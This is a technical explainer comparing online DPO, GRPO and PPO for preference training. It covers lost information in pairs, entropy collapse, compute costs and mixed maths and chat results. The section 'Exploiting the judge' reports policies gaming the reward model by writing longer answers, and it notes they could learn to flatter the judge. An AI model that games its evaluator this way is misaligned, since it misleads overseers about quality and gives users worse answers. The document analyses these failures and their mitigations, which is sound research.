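### What a single pair leaves out

Online DPO uses only which of two responses won, whereas PPO uses their scores. Only some versions of GRPO keep the size of the difference between scores. With two responses, subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of $+1$ and $-1$, whatever the scores. Lanchantin and colleagues' version subtracts the average without dividing, so it keeps the size of the difference. Online DPO still matched or beat it on most of their tests, which suggests that the missing information didn't matter much there. When a program marks answers only as right or wrong, a pair with one right and one wrong answer loses no information. The missing information should matter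 more for rare, serious failures, such as leaving out the essential warning in the earlier example.

Near-ties become more common as the policy improves and its answers become more alike. A judge must still pick a winner, and its choice may be mostly noise. This affects PPO less because nearly equal scores lead to nearly equal updates. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which can magnify a trivial difference as DPO's labels do.

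Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, like 01.AI, discarded close pairs, in their case those with scores less than 0.01 apart. They used extra prompts to replace the discarded pairs, which were about 18% of the total. Sampling more answers also helps. If scores follow a normal distribution, the average gap between the best and worst of four answers is 1.8 times the average gap between two. Noukhovitch and colleagues measured a factor of about two and found that the wider gap let them halve the number of updates without lowering the win rate, though the policy moved further from the starting model.

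Online DPO can't learn from a problem when its answers are all right or all wrong, however they are paired. In Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics experiments, this happened with roughly half the problems in each batch. GRPO can't learn from these problems either, because all the advantages are zero. PPO can if its value model predicted a different result, but its advantages shrink once those predictions are correct.

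Lanchantin and colleagues tested whether sampling eight answers and keeping two is wasteful by trying GroupDPO, which pairs every correct answer with every incorrect one and averages the losses. Three correct and five incorrect answers would give 15 pairs instead of one. GroupDPO performed about as well as a single random pair, and adding GRPO's loss made no substantial difference either. Noukhovitch and colleagues also compared online DPO with RLOO, a policy gradient method that scores each answer relative to the average of the others. Both methods sampled four answers per GSM8K problem. RLOO trained on all four and reached 50.0% in 385 minutes, while online DPO trained on two and reached 52.2% in 218 minutes.

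The discarded answers therefore seem to matter little for mathematics, where one correct and one incorrect answer already capture most of the information the checker provides. For open-ended requests, the middle answers could illustrate several ways to improve the policy, but these experiments didn't test that.

### Falling probabilities and lost variety

DPO can make both responses in a pair less likely. Lambert considers this a possible reason for offline DPO's weakness, though he says exactly how much it matters in practice isn't well known. Training on fresh pairs limits this effect. PPO, which doesn't train on pairs in this way, raises the probability of tokens that do better than expected, although it can move probability to untested answers when it penalises a bad one.

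An obvious remedy is to add a supervised term that directly raises the chosen response's log-probability. Lanchantin and colleagues tried this with online and semi-online DPO on mathematics and saw no benefit. In their runs, the chosen responses' probabilities hadn't fallen substantially. The term may still be useful in offline training, where earlier work reported gains. But if the developer divides it by the response's length, it favours short responses.

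Loss of variety is a more persistent problem. Lanchantin and colleagues tracked the entropy of the next token, which is high when the policy spreads probability over many tokens and low when it puts nearly all of it on one. On mathematics, entropy fell sharply in every online and semi-online run, including GRPO's, while on user requests it fell less. The offline run showed no such fall, but its measurements came from responses by the unchanged generator, so the trained policy's entropy may also have fallen.

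PPO should share this problem because it maximises the same kind of objective. At a low $\beta$, the best policy for the panicking user gives the warm reply almost every time, so maximising the objective means losing some variety. This loss is harmful when users want several different ideas, or when the policy stops sampling alternatives that might be better. Lanchantin and colleagues added a reward for entropy to DPO training at several strengths, but couldn't reliably keep entropy stable.

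*Diverse Preference Optimization* (DivPO, 2025) changes how the developer chooses the pairs. It takes a pool of responses and picks a rare one from the good responses as chosen and a common one from the poor responses as rejected. If the policy writes six good stories about a princess and one good story about a plumber, the plumber story becomes the chosen response. In the paper's tests on inventing characters and writing stories, this made the output more varied at similar quality. The method depends on a sensible measure of rarity, since an answer can also be rare because it is odd or off topic. PPO has no pairs to select, so its reward score would need to include variety.

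### Exploiting the judge

Fresh pairs give the policy repeated chances to find answers that the judge overrates. PPO has this problem to the same degree, because it also searches for answers that the reward model scores highly.

Length is the most familiar example. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained models on user requests, answers grew longer during online and semi-online training because the reward model scored long ones higher. To limit this, they chose the checkpoint with the best reward after correcting for length. This avoids the worst results but doesn't stop the policy from learning to write longer answers.

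On mathematics, some online DPO runs with a fixed reference policy collapsed into extremely short answers, and accuracy fell. The checker had labelled each answer correctly, but the model's shorter answers were more often correct early in training, so the policy learned from the pairs to favour short answers. Updating the reference policy along with the generator prevented the collapse, and answers then grew gradually longer.

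DPO training also sometimes diverged suddenly for numerical reasons. The optimiser, Adam, divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size plus a small constant. If the constant is too small, noise in tiny gradients produces full-sized updates. Lanchantin and colleagues found that a larger constant made training more stable. PPO can be unstable too, and both of Noukhovitch and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter PPO runs had an unexplained spike in their distance from the starting model.

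A larger reward model is one defence against exploitation. In Noukhovitch and colleagues' summarisation experiments, it let the policy reach the same win rate while staying closer to the starting model. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (2025) modifies the DPO loss to guard against wrong labels, overrated answers and excessive length. After three rounds with a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, the version with all three safeguards had a higher length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 than plain online DPO or any single safeguard. A correction for length works only because the developer already knows about that bias, and it wouldn't stop the policy from learning, for example, to flatter the judge.

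### Computing costs

Offline DPO needs the fewest resources of these methods because its responses and labels already exist. The online methods all must generate and judge new responses, but they differ in what they then train.

| | Offline DPO | Online DPO | GRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New responses per prompt | None | Two or more | A group, often eight or more | Often one |
| Judging during training | None | Every response or pair | Every response | Every response |
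| Responses used in the update | Two | Two | The whole group | Every sampled response |
| Value model | No | No | No | Yes |

The value model accounts for much of the time and memory PPO needs. Its memory use forces smaller batches, and it must also be trained. Noukhovitch and colleagues give these as the reasons PPO took more than twice as long as online DPO in their 8-billion-parameter experiment.

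GRPO avoids the value model but processes more responses in each update. In Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, raising the group size from four to eight improved accuracy on Math500 from 55.7% to 58.1%, and a group of twelve brought no further gain. Online DPO may also sample eight responses, but it trains on only two, which reduces memory use. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that GRPO also has to wait for the slowest response in a group before it can update. Online DPO has the same delay if it picks the best and worst responses from a group.

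According to Lambert, calculating the reference policy's log-probabilities in advance halves peak memory use. 01.AI did this for each round of Yi-Lightning's training, but online DPO can't do it for answers the policy hasn't generated yet.

In Noukhovitch and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter run, generating responses and then training on them took 54 seconds per step, 21 for generation and 33 for training. Running the two at the same time cut each step to 39 seconds. Perfect overlap would have cut it to 33, but the processes slowed each other down and had to exchange data. Noukhovitch and colleagues also found that a specialised generation library was 12 times faster than a standard training library at writing short responses with a 7-billion-parameter model.

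Online training can still take much longer than offline training. In Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh's experiments, online GRPO took more than 12 times as long as offline GRPO when generation and training didn't overlap. Their modified offline version took about twice as long as the ordinary one. A judge that reasons before each verdict would add to the training time, but on GSM8K the program that checked answers took only a tenth of a second per step.

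### Lambert's verdict and current use

In the early 2026 version of his book, Lambert judges that DPO and its relatives are "a hair behind" reinforcement learning. That verdict is fair for DPO as most people use it, but the three studies he cites don't establish that fully online DPO is behind. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* tested only offline DPO, and Xu and colleagues tested offline and iterative DPO. Tajwar and colleagues recommended combining a contrastive loss with on-policy sampling, which is more an argument for online DPO than against it.

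He also thinks that the data and the starting model matter far more than the choice of algorithm, and he advises most developers to begin with DPO on synthetic preference pairs. Well-known models trained with DPO or a variant include Llama 3 Instruct, Nemotron-4 340B and Tulu 3. However, he expects preference training to move back towards reinforcement learning, because developers now need the infrastructure for it to train reasoning models anyway. Once a team has a system that generates and scores answers throughout training, offline DPO's simplicity matters less. Online DPO can run on the same system, so choosing between it and GRPO then mostly means choosing a loss function.

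GRPO became the usual choice for reasoning models after its success with DeepSeek-R1. These models learn mainly from problems with checkable answers, but they also need to handle requests that no program can check. Lanchantin and colleagues tested whether online DPO could train models for both kinds of task, using a checker for mathematics and a reward model for user requests. They used GPT-4o to evaluate responses on two chat benchmarks.

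| Online DPO training | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Mathematics only | 58.7 | 36.2 | 34.9 |
| User requests only | 35.0 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| User requests, then mathematics | 54.7 | 71.9 | 62.3 |
| Mathematics, then user requests | 33.3 | 78.8 | 61.2 |
| Both together | 57.3 | 65.6 | 57.1 |

Training on user requests alone lowered the policy's Math500 score by 12 points and erased the gains from earlier mathematics training, even though every response was fresh. The policy was no longer training on mathematics problems, and the reward model evidently rewarded habits that made the policy's solutions worse. Training on user requests and mathematics problems in the same batch kept nearly all the improvement on mathematics and gave slightly higher chat scores than training on user requests alone.

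The policy with the highest AlpacaEval 2 score was the worst at mathematics. It had learned mathematics first and then trained on 100,000 samples of user requests, whereas the run on user requests alone used 1,000 prompts, so its lead doesn't show that learning mathematics first is best for chat. It scored far above the original 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, without further training, which got 43.5 on AlpacaEval 2 but solved twice as many Math500 problems. A developer who chose by AlpacaEval 2 alone would have picked the wrong model for users who need correct answers.
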